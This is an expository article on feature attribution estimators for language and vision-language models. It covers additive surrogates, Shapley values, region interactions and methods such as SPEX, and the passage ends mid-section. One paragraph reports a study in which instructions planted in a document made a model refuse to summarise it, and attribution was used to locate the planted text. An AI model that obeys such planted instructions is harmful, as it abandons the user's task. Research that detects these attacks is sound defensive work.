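# Learned non-linear attribution estimators and feature interactions

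## What does an attribution estimator predict, and what makes it linear?

Feature attribution measures how much a trained model's output depends on each piece of its input. An attribution method takes one output, such as an answer to a question about a picture, and gives each piece of the input a score. Developers use the scores to check whether an answer rests on the right evidence, such as the correct bar of a chart or the one sentence in a long document that contains the fact. The direct way to obtain the scores is to remove pieces of the input and run the model again. Each removal requires another run, which soon takes too much compute for a large model that writes thousands of words per answer.

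An attribution estimator is a small trained model that predicts the effect of such removals without carrying them out. Most estimators add up one score per piece, and a sum of this kind cannot represent cases where one piece matters only when another is present. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) concede in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* that their estimator may miss such cases, and they suggest non-linear estimators as a possible remedy. Whether the remedy can work depends on which part of the estimator is non-linear, and explaining this precisely requires some definitions.

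### Regions, ablations and masks

Suppose a bar chart shows a company's sales, 40 in 2021 and 55 in 2022, with the value printed on each bar. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) receives the chart and the question "How much did sales rise?" and answers "15". The model's encoder turns the chart into vision tokens, each a list of numbers representing a small patch of the picture. The model then writes its answer one text token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Information passes from the picture to the answer through attention. At every layer, several attention heads each compute a weight for every earlier token, and that weight sets how much of the token's content flows into the next step.

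A *region* is the unit that receives a score. The chart might have four regions: the 2021 bar, the 2022 bar, the title and the axes. Kang and colleagues form regions automatically by clustering vision tokens with similar features, and typically get 16 to 128 per image. In text, a region can be a single token or a whole sentence.

*Ablation* removes a region from the model's input. Kang and colleagues do this by setting the raw attention score of every token in the region to minus infinity, in all layers and heads, so that its attention weight becomes zero and no information flows from it into the text. The other tokens keep their positions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for text, deletes the sentence. LIME, an older method described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), replaces an image patch with the average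 of its neighbours. The model can still react to the averaged patch, so scores from different kinds of ablation need not agree.

A *mask* is a list $m$ with one entry per region. The entry $m_k$ is 1 if region $k$ stays in the input and 0 if ablation removes it. The model's output under that mask is $f(m)$, which here is the log-probability of "15", the same fixed answer for every mask. A value near 0 means the model is almost certain to produce "15", and −3 means a probability of about 5 per cent.

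$K$ regions give $2^K$ masks, which is 65,536 for 16 regions and more than $10^{15}$ for 50. These are too many to measure $f$ on all of them, so researchers fit a *surrogate*, a simpler function that predicts $f(m)$ from the mask $m$.

### What a sum of scores leaves out

The usual surrogate is *additive*. It consists of a constant plus the scores of the regions that stay in:

$$\hat f(m) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k s_k$$

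Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing attribution methods, including LIME, share this form. The form is appealing because the scores are themselves the explanation, so one can colour each region by its $s_k$ and read the picture directly.

Now let the title and axes stay in place while the two bars come and go. The values below are invented for illustration.

| 2021 bar | 2022 bar | $f(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
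| kept | kept | −0.2 |
| kept | ablated | −3.0 |
| ablated | kept | −2.8 |
| ablated | ablated | −3.4 |

Starting from neither bar, the 2021 bar alone raises $f$ by 0.4 and the 2022 bar alone raises it by 0.6. Both together raise it by 3.2. The 2.2 left over is the *interaction* of the two regions, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

$$I_{ij} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } i) - f(\text{only } j) + f(\text{neither})$$

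$$I = -0.2 + 3.0 + 2.8 - 3.4 = 2.2$$

The two regions interact in this case because subtracting 40 from 55 requires both numbers. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the same quantity, under the name discrete derivative, and explains its sign. The interaction is positive when the presence of one region raises the other's contribution, and negative when it lowers it, as might happen if the chart printed the same figure in two places.

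An additive surrogate has zero interaction for every pair, because the terms cancel when we substitute the formula for $\hat f$ into the definition: $(b + s_i + s_j) - (b + s_i) - (b + s_j) + b = 0$. Therefore, no choice of scores can reproduce all four rows of the table.

An interaction between two regions holds for one setting of the other regions, so the same two bars might interact differently if the axes were removed. Larger groups can also interact. *Faith-Shap* and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) both define these larger interactions recursively, so that the interaction of three regions is the change in the interaction of two of them when the third is added.

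The size of an interaction also depends on the scale on which $f$ is measured. Suppose either of two regions alone triples the probability of an answer, from 5 to 15 per cent, and both together raise it to 45 per cent. In log-probability the effects add up, so the interaction is zero. In plain probability the interaction is 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. *ContextCite* fits its surrogate to the logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a sum of scores can fall outside the range of a probability, 0 to 1.

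Real models sometimes behave additively. In one *ContextCite* example, the language model Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of removing both is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### One number per region

When regions interact, a single score has to deal with the shared part somehow, and the two standard definitions deal with it differently.

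The *leave-one-out effect* of a region is the drop in $f$ when only that region is removed. For the 2021 bar it is −0.2 − (−2.8) = 2.6, and for the 2022 bar it is −0.2 − (−3.0) = 2.8. These add up to 5.4, but removing both bars lowers $f$ by only 3.2. The sum is 2.2 larger because each bar's score includes the whole interaction between them, so adding the scores counts it twice.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the members of a team. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes it as a random process: put the regions in a random order, add them one at a time to an empty input, and credit each with the change that it brings. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. As a formula, with $S$ running over the sets of regions that could already be in place before $i$ arrives,

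$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $K$ regions and $f(S)$ is the output with only the regions in $S$ kept. If the two bars are the only regions in play, there are two orders. The 2021 bar gains 0.4 when it comes first and 2.6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is (0.4 + 2.6)/2 = 1.5. For the 2022 bar it is (0.6 + 2.8)/2 = 1.7. The total is 3.2, the full difference between both bars and neither, and this holds in general: Shapley values always add up to the whole effect.

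Shapley values split the interaction of 2.2 equally between the two bars, so each bar's score is its solo effect plus 1.1, which gives 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5 and 0.6 + 1.1 = 1.7. A reader cannot recover the interaction from these scores alone, because a model in which the bars contributed 1.5 and 1.7 independently would have the same Shapley values.

### Fitting one input or training for many

A *per-input* surrogate is fitted from scratch for each question. *ContextCite* draws random masks, runs the language model once for each, and fits $b$ and the scores with a linear regression that pushes most scores to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 runs were enough even for contexts with many sentences, because a given statement usually depends on few of them. The regression can also give some masks more weight than others. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make it return Shapley values,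 and called the procedure Kernel SHAP. These weights favour masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. Equal weights did better in the *ContextCite* comparison, especially with few runs. Removing the sentences they picked out lowered the probability of the response more.

Whatever the weights, the result covers one input. The next chart needs its own ablations.

An *amortised estimator* needs ablations only during training, and can then score a new chart without them. It is trained on ablations of a collection of inputs to compute scores from features, which are quantities that one ordinary run of the model already produces. A natural choice is the *attention features* of a region, the attention weights from the generated text to that region, with one number per layer and attention head. The trained part that turns features into scores is the estimator's *head*, which is unrelated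 to the attention heads of the model under study. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) puts the training of its estimator, AT2, at roughly 64,000 runs of the language model. A per-input method that needs 32 runs each time would use that many after about 2,000 inputs.

Amortisation predates the use of attention features. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a separate explainer model that outputs Shapley value estimates in a single pass, and *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains such models on noisy score estimates that take little compute to produce. Amortisation can reduce accuracy. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), the amortised model had the lowest squared error of the methods compared, but its scores correlated less well with the reference values than those of Kernel SHAP with 2,000 or more model evaluations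 per input, which used orders of magnitude more compute.

### Two meanings of "linear"

Papers on attribution call an estimator linear for two separate reasons, and most of the confusion about non-linear estimators comes from running them together.

An estimator is *linear in the mask* if it adds up the scores of the kept regions. This is the additive formula above. An estimator is *linear in the features* if each score is a weighted sum of the region's features:

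$$s_k = \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell h}\, a_k^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $a_k^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that region $k$ receives from head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $w_{\ell h}$ is a learned weight. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads needs 784 such weights. AT2 and vStream (Kang et al.) are linear in both senses.

If a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, replaces the weighted sum, then $s_k = g(a_k)$ for some curved function $g$, and the estimator is no longer linear in the features. It could, for instance, ignore an attention weight below some threshold and count it heavily above. But the features come from one run on the complete chart, so each score is fixed before anyone chooses a mask, and the surrogate still adds the scores up. The estimator is therefore non-linear in the features but still additive in the mask, and its interaction for the two bars is still zero.

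The same is true of a more elaborate head that computes the 2021 bar's score from the features of all four regions at once. With information about the 2022 bar, it may well produce a better score for the 2021 bar. But it still outputs one number per region, and the sum of those numbers cannot contain the 2.2.

To represent an interaction, the mask itself has to enter in a way that is not a sum. One option is a term for each pair of regions, which counts only when both are present:

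$$\hat f(m) = b + \sum_k m_k s_k + \sum_{i<j} m_i m_j t_{ij}$$

With $b = -3.4$, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 and a pair term of 2.2, this surrogate reproduces every row of the table. The pair term could be a weighted sum of attention features, which would make the estimator linear in the features but non-additive in the mask. Another option is to pool the features of the kept regions and then apply the curved function, as in $g(\sum_k m_k a_k)$. This surrogate can express interactions, unlike the additive MLP, which applies the curved function to each region before summing.

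### LDS and top-k drop

*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution predicts what the model does when its input changes. Two metrics for it recur in this literature.

To compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), one draws a batch of random masks and, for each mask, adds up the scores of the kept regions and measures the real output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if they put the masks in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order matters, so the LDS is the same whether $f$ is a probability or its logarithm. For the four masks in the chart example, the Shapley scores sum to 0, 1.5, 1.7 and 3.2, and the measured values are −3.4, −3.0, −2.8 and −0.2. The order is the same, so the LDS is 1 despite the interaction.

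The *top-k drop* is the fall in log-probability when the $k$ regions with the highest scores are removed together. With the 2022 bar ranked first, the top-1 drop is 2.8 and the top-2 drop is 3.2. A larger drop means the method found regions that matter more to the answer. For $k = 1$, no method can beat the leave-one-out effect, because it ranks first the region whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

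## When does adding up region scores give the wrong answer?

When regions interact, adding up their scores gives the wrong answer for some masks. Two models that behave in opposite ways can even have the same scores. Both problems can occur with only two regions.

### AND, OR and exclusive-or

Let $f$ be 1 when the model gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the AND example, the model needs both regions. In the OR example, either region is enough. In the exclusive-or example, the model is right only if it is given exactly one region.

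The table below compares three scores for each region: its leave-one-out effect, its Shapley value and its slope in the *best additive fit*. This fit is the additive surrogate with the least squared error on one input, here weighting all four masks equally. No additive estimator can have a lower error on that input, however it computes its scores. A region's slope in this fit is the average of $f$ over the masks that keep the region, minus the average over the masks that ablate it. For AND, the slope is (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and for OR it is (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

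| | AND | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ with neither region | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f$ with one region | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $f$ with both regions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each region | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each region | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slope of each region in the best additive fit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant of the best additive fit | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
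| Share of variance that the best additive fit explains | 67% | 67% | 0% |

Shapley values and the best additive fit produce the same map for both AND and OR. Yet removing one region destroys the answer in the AND case and changes nothing in the OR case. The two additive fits differ only in their constants, which a coloured map does not show. The LDS does not distinguish the cases either, because it is 0.82 for both over these four masks.

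Leave-one-out effects differ between AND and OR, but adding them up gives the wrong answer for both. For OR, each effect is 0, which suggests that the model uses neither region, although removing both loses the answer. For AND, the effects add up to 2, twice the real effect of removing both.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives a geometric picture of the problem. The four values of $f$ are heights above the corners of a square. An additive surrogate is a plane, and an interaction means that no plane passes through all four points. The best-fitting plane misses each point by a quarter of the interaction. The two bars in the sales chart had an interaction of 2.2, so the plane is off by 0.55 in log-probability. For the complete chart it predicts −0.75 instead of −0.2, or a 47 per cent chance of the answer "15" where the model gives 82 per cent.

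In the exclusive-or case, the best-fitting plane is flat at 0.5, so the attribution map is zero everywhere. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) constructs an admissions model that behaves this way. The model computes $g + d - 2gd$ from an applicant's gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, and admits the applicant if the result is positive. Consider an applicant for whom both are 1. If we average over the unknown features, the score is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only one is known, and 0 when both are known. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, even though the model rejects this applicant and would have admitted them if their gender had been different.

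### How the fit worsens with more regions

An answer may need more than two regions. Suppose it needs $k$ of them, so that $f(m) = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k$, and the masks keep each region with probability ½. How much of the variance of $f$ can a sum of region scores explain?

The calculation is easier with $x_i = 2m_i - 1$, which is 1 for a kept region and −1 for an ablated one. Then $m_i = (1 + x_i)/2$, and multiplying out gives

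$$f = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1 + x_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2^k} \sum_{S} \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

where $S$ runs over all $2^k$ subsets of the $k$ regions, and the empty subset contributes the constant. This is the Fourier expansion of $f$. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves the two facts that we need. The products are uncorrelated with one another under these random masks, and the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant.

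All $2^k - 1$ remaining coefficients equal $2^{-k}$, so each product carries the same amount of variance. An additive surrogate can use only the $k$ products that consist of a single $x_i$. Since the products are uncorrelated, the best additive fit keeps exactly those terms and loses the others. The share of variance that it explains is therefore

$$\frac{k}{2^k - 1}$$

This comes to 0.67 for two regions, 0.43 for three, 0.27 for four, 0.16 for five and about 0.01 for ten. The same shares hold for $k$ interchangeable regions, because swapping kept with ablated and 1 with 0 turns OR into AND.

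Shapley values and slopes agree in the table only because the examples are small. When five regions are all necessary, each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, a Shapley value of 0.2 and a slope of 0.06. All three are correct by their own definitions, so a map is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

Requiring every region is also an extreme case. If any two of three regions are enough, the expansion has a coefficient of ½ on each single $x_i$ and −½ on the product of all three (with the output coded as 1 and −1), so a sum of region scores explains three quarters of the variance.

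The choice of masks matters just as much. If they keep each region with probability $p$, the share for AND becomes

$$\frac{k\,p^{k-1}(1-p)}{1-p^k}$$

With $p = 0.9$, a sum explains 95 per cent of the variance for two necessary regions and 80 per cent for five, because such masks rarely remove two of the regions at once. For two interchangeable regions, the share falls to 18 per cent, because $f$ changes only when a mask removes both, which is rare. An additive surrogate can look excellent or poor on the same model, depending on how many regions the test removes.

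### How softmax attention creates interactions

Interactions between duplicates follow directly from how attention works. An attention head converts its raw scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1. Ablating one region therefore increases all the other weights.

Suppose a document contains the same fact in two places. An attention head gives each copy a weight of 0.4 and everything else combined 0.2, so the fact receives 0.8. Removing one copy raises the other's weight to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the total weight on the fact falls by only 0.13. Removing both copies reduces it to 0. The two single drops add up to 0.27, but the joint drop is 0.8, and the interaction is 0.8 − 0.67 − 0.67 + 0 = −0.53. The head behaves much like an OR, since either copy alone keeps most of the weight on the fact.

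The effect depends on how much of the attention the duplicates hold. If each copy has a weight of 0.04 and the rest of the document has 0.92, removing one copy lowers the total by 0.038. The two individual drops sum to 0.077, close to the drop of 0.08 from removing both copies.

Other parts of a network produce interactions of the opposite sign. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that receives $m_1 + m_2 - 1$ computes the AND of the two regions exactly.

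*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with any number of layers and any weights cannot equal an additive model on all texts, unless the additive model's output is constant or depends only on the first token. The proof uses a text that repeats a single word. Softmax attention weights add up to 1, so the attention output is an average of identical vectors and stays the same however often the word appears. In an additive model, each further copy would have to add its score.

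The theorem assumes a transformer without positional embeddings, which encode each token's position. Leemann and colleagues also tested ordinary transformers with positional embeddings. They trained these models on artificial texts labeled by an additive rule, then fed them repetitions of the word "perfect". The outputs barely changed with the number of repetitions. However, the theorem only rules out a transformer matching an additive model exactly on every text. It sets no minimum error for a particular text, so a transformer could still be close to additive there.

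### Where the examples turn up

Questions that compare things tend to resemble a logical AND. The sales chart is a mild example because either bar alone raises the log-probability a little, and the best additive fit explains 81 per cent of the variance over its four masks. Tsang and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognises a cat from the combination of ear, nose and fur. If the classifier strictly required all three, the best additive fit would explain 43 per cent of the variance.

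OR arises when a document states the same fact more than once. An annual report, for example, might give the revenue in its summary and again in a later section. The leave-one-out effect of each sentence is then close to 0, and a developer who relies on it could conclude that the model knew the figure from its training data. Shapley values credit both sentences, but they don't show that either sentence alone would have been enough.

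Both patterns can occur in a single question. Suppose someone asks which country a film's director was born in. Two sentences each name the director, and a third gives the director's birthplace. The model needs the birthplace sentence and at least one of the other two.

| | Each sentence naming the director | Birthplace sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.67 |
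| Slope of the best additive fit | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The birthplace sentence dominates all three maps. The director's name is just as necessary, but its credit is either missing or spread over two sentences. Although the best additive fit explains 73 per cent of the variance, its map does not show half of the reasoning.

Negation can reverse the sign of a word's effect. "Bad" alone makes a review more negative, but in "not bad" it helps make the review more positive. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* treats this interaction as necessary for a working sentiment model. It gives question answering as a second example, since a good model matches words in the question to phrases in the passage.

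### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose the *Shapley residual*, a measure for detecting whether the Shapley values for a given input obscure an interaction.

The masks are the corners of a cube with one dimension per region, and each edge adds one region. For region $i$, each edge that adds $i$ is labelled with the resulting change in $f$, and every other edge is labelled 0. If $i$ contributes the same amount whatever else is present, some function on the corners has differences along the edges that equal these labels. Otherwise, least squares gives the function whose differences are closest to them. In both cases, the Shapley value of $i$ is the function's value at the full input minus its value at the empty input. The Shapley residual of $i$ is the label minus the function's difference on each edge. All residuals are zero exactly when $f$ is additive.

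Kumar and colleagues compare two models, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. At the input (1, 1, 1), both output 3, and every feature in both has a Shapley value of 1. The residuals of the additive model are all zero, but in the other model $x_2$ and $x_3$ have non-zero residuals. The residual of the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is zero, which means the two interact only with each other.

They also apply the method to a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, the tree's average prediction is 0.24 when neither is known, 0.40 when only the light level is known, 0.25 when only the hour is known, and 0.01 when both are known. Learning the light level therefore adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when it is known, and these effects average to a Shapley value of −0.04. The large residual is a sign that the light level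 matters, even though a reader would take it to be unimportant from its Shapley value.

The warning does not show which kind of interaction is present. For AND and OR, each region's residual has the same size on every edge and differs only in sign, so its overall length, which the experiments use, is the same for both. Computing the residual exactly also requires evaluating $f$ on every mask, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether people who see the residuals make better decisions.

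### Error bounds for additive scores

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how large the error of a sum must be even with the best possible scores. It defines the deletion error for a set of features as the gap between the true drop in $f$ after removing the set and the sum of its scores. The insertion error is the corresponding gap for adding the set to an empty input. The paper totals each error over all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features and uses linear programming to find lower bounds on the totals.

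Removing any non-empty set of features from an AND of all $d$ features lowers the output by exactly 1. The scores in every such set would have to sum to 1, which is impossible for two or more features. You et al. computed the smallest possible total deletion error for 2 to 20 features and found that it grows by a factor of about 1.94 per feature. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the error keeps growing exponentially beyond 20 features.

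The total error grows more slowly than the number of subsets, which doubles with each feature, so the average error per subset shrinks from 0.25 for two features to 0.18 for twenty. Insertion error is a poor measure of a map's quality here. If every score is 0, the sum is right for all subsets except the full set, so the total insertion error is only 1, even though the map doesn't show that the answer depends on every feature. To get an insertion error that seems to grow exponentially, You and colleagues need a slightly more complicated function, the sum of two ANDs that share some features.

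You et al. describe the features in these functions as correlated. However, their proofs use only the fact that the features are multiplied together, which is an interaction in $f$ and does not depend on correlations in the data.

They also prove that if the surrogate may give scores to groups of features, one group per product is enough to bring both errors to zero, much as the pair term did for the sales chart, but someone has to find the right groups. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* notes that any function of the mask is a weighted sum of ANDs. For $K$ regions, that sum can have up to $2^K - 1$ terms besides the constant, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a real model needs only a few.

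### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a claim that sounds much stronger, that Shapley values may be no better than guessing for some common questions. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. A method is *linear*, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature. Shapley-based methods have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient between a baseline and the input.

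Suppose a user wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan, and looks only at the score for income. The theorem states that no rule for reading that score can guarantee better results than random guessing. Any gain in detecting one effect comes with an equal loss in detecting the other.

The proof assumes that the feature varies over a continuous range and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks does. One can then fix the model's behaviour near the input and change it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. A model with a single feature is enough, so the theorem does not depend on interactions.

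Nor does it carry over directly to masks. A region is either kept or ablated, and there is no "elsewhere" in which to bend the function. If there is only one region, its score is $f(\text{kept}) - f(\text{ablated})$, which describes its effect completely. With two regions, AND and OR produce a similar failure for a different reason. The Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot reveal whether removing region 1 alone would change the answer. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses yet another problem, the ranking of correlated features.)

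Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. With continuous features, this can take many evaluations. They estimate that reliably detecting whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000. With masks, a narrow question takes far fewer. For example, checking whether an answer stays the same without two particular sentences takes one extra run.

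### When a sum is good enough

The main defence of additive scores is that they are short, readable and nearly correct when interactions are weak. With two regions, the best additive fit misses each mask by a quarter of the interaction, so an interaction of 0.1 in log-probability leads to errors of 0.025, which hardly anyone would notice. Additive scores are also more accurate when attention is spread thinly over a long document, as the example with weights of 0.04 shows. The Antarctica example of Cohen-Wang and colleagues was nearly additive. Whether interactions are generally this weak in large models has to be measured.

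A sum that predicts poorly can still be useful if the user only wants to know which regions matter most. Leemann and colleagues provide evidence for this despite their theorem. Their surrogate, SLALOM, gives each token a value for its effect on its own and an importance that determines its weight relative to the other tokens. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70 per cent less squared error than the closest competitor. They also ran a deletion test on film reviews, which removes tokens in the order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction falls. Ordinary Shapley values did as well on this test as the best version of SLALOM, with an average of 0.032 for both (lower is better). SLALOM's value and importance had to be merged for this test, because ranking tokens requires a single score for each.

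## How much do interactions matter in real language and vision-language models?

How much interactions matter depends heavily on the task. When a language model summarises a news article, a sum of sentence scores ranks the effects of removing sentences almost correctly. When a model must combine facts from several places to answer a question, even the best additive fit leaves roughly half or more of the variance unexplained. Interactions account for all of the unexplained variance, because each mask gives exactly one output. This variance is also the most that a non-additive estimator could gain over the best additive fit.

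### Summaries and simple questions

The best evidence for additive surrogates comes from *ContextCite*, which fits a separate surrogate for each statement in a response, using masks that keep each context sentence with probability ½. It fits them with LASSO, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also counted the sentences relevant to each statement, meaning those whose removal alone changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. When Llama-3-8B summarised news articles, 95 per cent of its statements had at most 11 relevant sentences. When it answered questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles, 95 per cent had at most 6. This count misses sentences that state the same fact, because removing one leaves the other in place.

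They fitted each surrogate on 256 masks, then checked the fit by plotting predicted against measured outputs for randomly chosen examples. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for 16 news summaries, with a median of 0.95, and from 0.37 to 0.96 for 16 examples from Natural Questions, with a median of 0.81. In the worst Natural Questions example, the logit of the response varied by only about 3 across all masks, compared with 15 or more in the others, so there was little variation to predict. Low variation does not explain the second-worst example, which had a correlation of 0.47 and a range of about 35.

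A high rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since even a pure AND of two regions reaches 0.82.

In one example, Llama-3-8B named Steven Wilson when asked which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. *ContextCite* correctly gave the four highest scores, all between 1.46 and 1.82, to sentences about Wilson, his work with King Crimson, his album and its release date. But these additive scores don't show whether the answer needs all four sentences or would stay the same without one of them.

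Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report failures from a test in which they planted hostile instructions in the text. The planted passage received the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. One of the misses, with the smaller model Phi-3-mini, involved an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise the article, and the model did refuse, but *ContextCite* gave the top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refuses even without the planted text. If the planted text would also have been enough by itself to cause a refusal, this is a case of OR, and the model would still refuse if only the top-ranked sentence were removed.

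### Searching for interactions with SPEX

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's behaviour a sum of individual effects misses, and built a method to find the interactions responsible. They start from the Fourier expansion in the previous section, which writes $f$ as a weighted sum of products of the $x_i$, with one weight for each set of regions. They assume that only a few weights are large and that these belong to small sets. Even so, a text of 100 words has about 79 million sets of up to five words, far too many for a regression.

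SPEX avoids listing every set of regions by choosing its masks in a structured way. It combines eight random patterns of regions in all 256 possible ways to produce 256 masks. It then runs the model on each mask and computes the Fourier transform of the outputs, which gives 256 totals, each the sum of the weights of a great many sets. Since few weights are large, many of the totals contain just one large weight.

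SPEX next has to identify the set that weight belongs to. Suppose the set is regions 1 and 3. If SPEX flips region 1 in every mask of the group, ablating it where it was kept and keeping it where it was ablated, the total changes sign, because $x_1$ does. Flipping region 3 also changes the sign, while flipping region 2 or 4 has no effect. Flipping each region in turn would identify any set, but for 100 regions it would take 100 repetitions of the group. SPEX needs only 40 because it flips many regions at a time, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair messages sent over a noisy line. The code can identify sets of up to five regions and tolerates some wrong signs, which the small weights in the same total can cause.

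SPEX then estimates the identified weight and subtracts it from every other total that includes it. This often leaves another total with a single large weight, so SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more weights. It uses three independent groups of masks to make two large weights less likely to remain mixed together. For a text of 93 to 215 regions, the procedure takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs of the model. Two such texts require about as much computation as the entire training of AT2.

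The experiments covered three tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged the sentiment of film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from DROP, which requires operations such as adding, counting and sorting over a passage, and from HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average share of variance that each surrogate explains over 10,000 random masks per input, where each mask removes half of the regions on average.

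| Task and type of region | Regions | Sum of scores | Sum plus pair terms | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
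| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The sums come from a regression on equally weighted masks, with at least 20 masks per score, so they should be close to the best additive fit. Interactions therefore account for about 62 per cent of the variance for short HotpotQA contexts. Pair terms recover 25 of those 62 points, so an estimator restricted to pairs would miss more than half of the variance due to interactions. Adding groups of three sentences brings the total share explained to 77 per cent, and adding groups of four brings it to 84 per cent. Short film reviews are much simpler, and pair terms recover three quarters of the variance that a sum misses.

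For the shortest texts, with up to 14 regions, SPEX's budget of masks exceeds the number of possible masks, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that SPEX can predict unseen masks. SPEX's advantage over a sum falls from a peak of 25 points for reviews of 32 to 63 words to 12 points for the longest reviews. This drop doesn't mean that interactions fade, because the share that a sum leaves unexplained grows from 16 to 41 per cent as reviews get longer, while SPEX captures a smaller part of that share.

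Some of the interactions are easy to interpret. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", an additive method assigns positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, whereas SPEX assigns it to the pair. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

In another example, Kang, Butler and colleagues tested an explanation by changing the input. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the people on the track, and added a closing sentence about not having stretched. Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX found negative effects for many words in the closing sentence and a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". When the researchers removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, though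 they tested this on only one prompt.

### Finding interactions with boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs per input are too many for large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by exploiting a regularity in the interactions. When a set of regions has one of the largest weights, the subsets formed by removing one region usually do too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, on average more than 80 per cent of these subsets were also top-ranked.

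Decision trees suit this structure. A tree predicts $f(m)$ by checking whether one region is present, then checking another region within each branch, and so on. A path that checks three regions can represent an interaction among all three. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous trees, then sums the outputs of all the trees to make its prediction.

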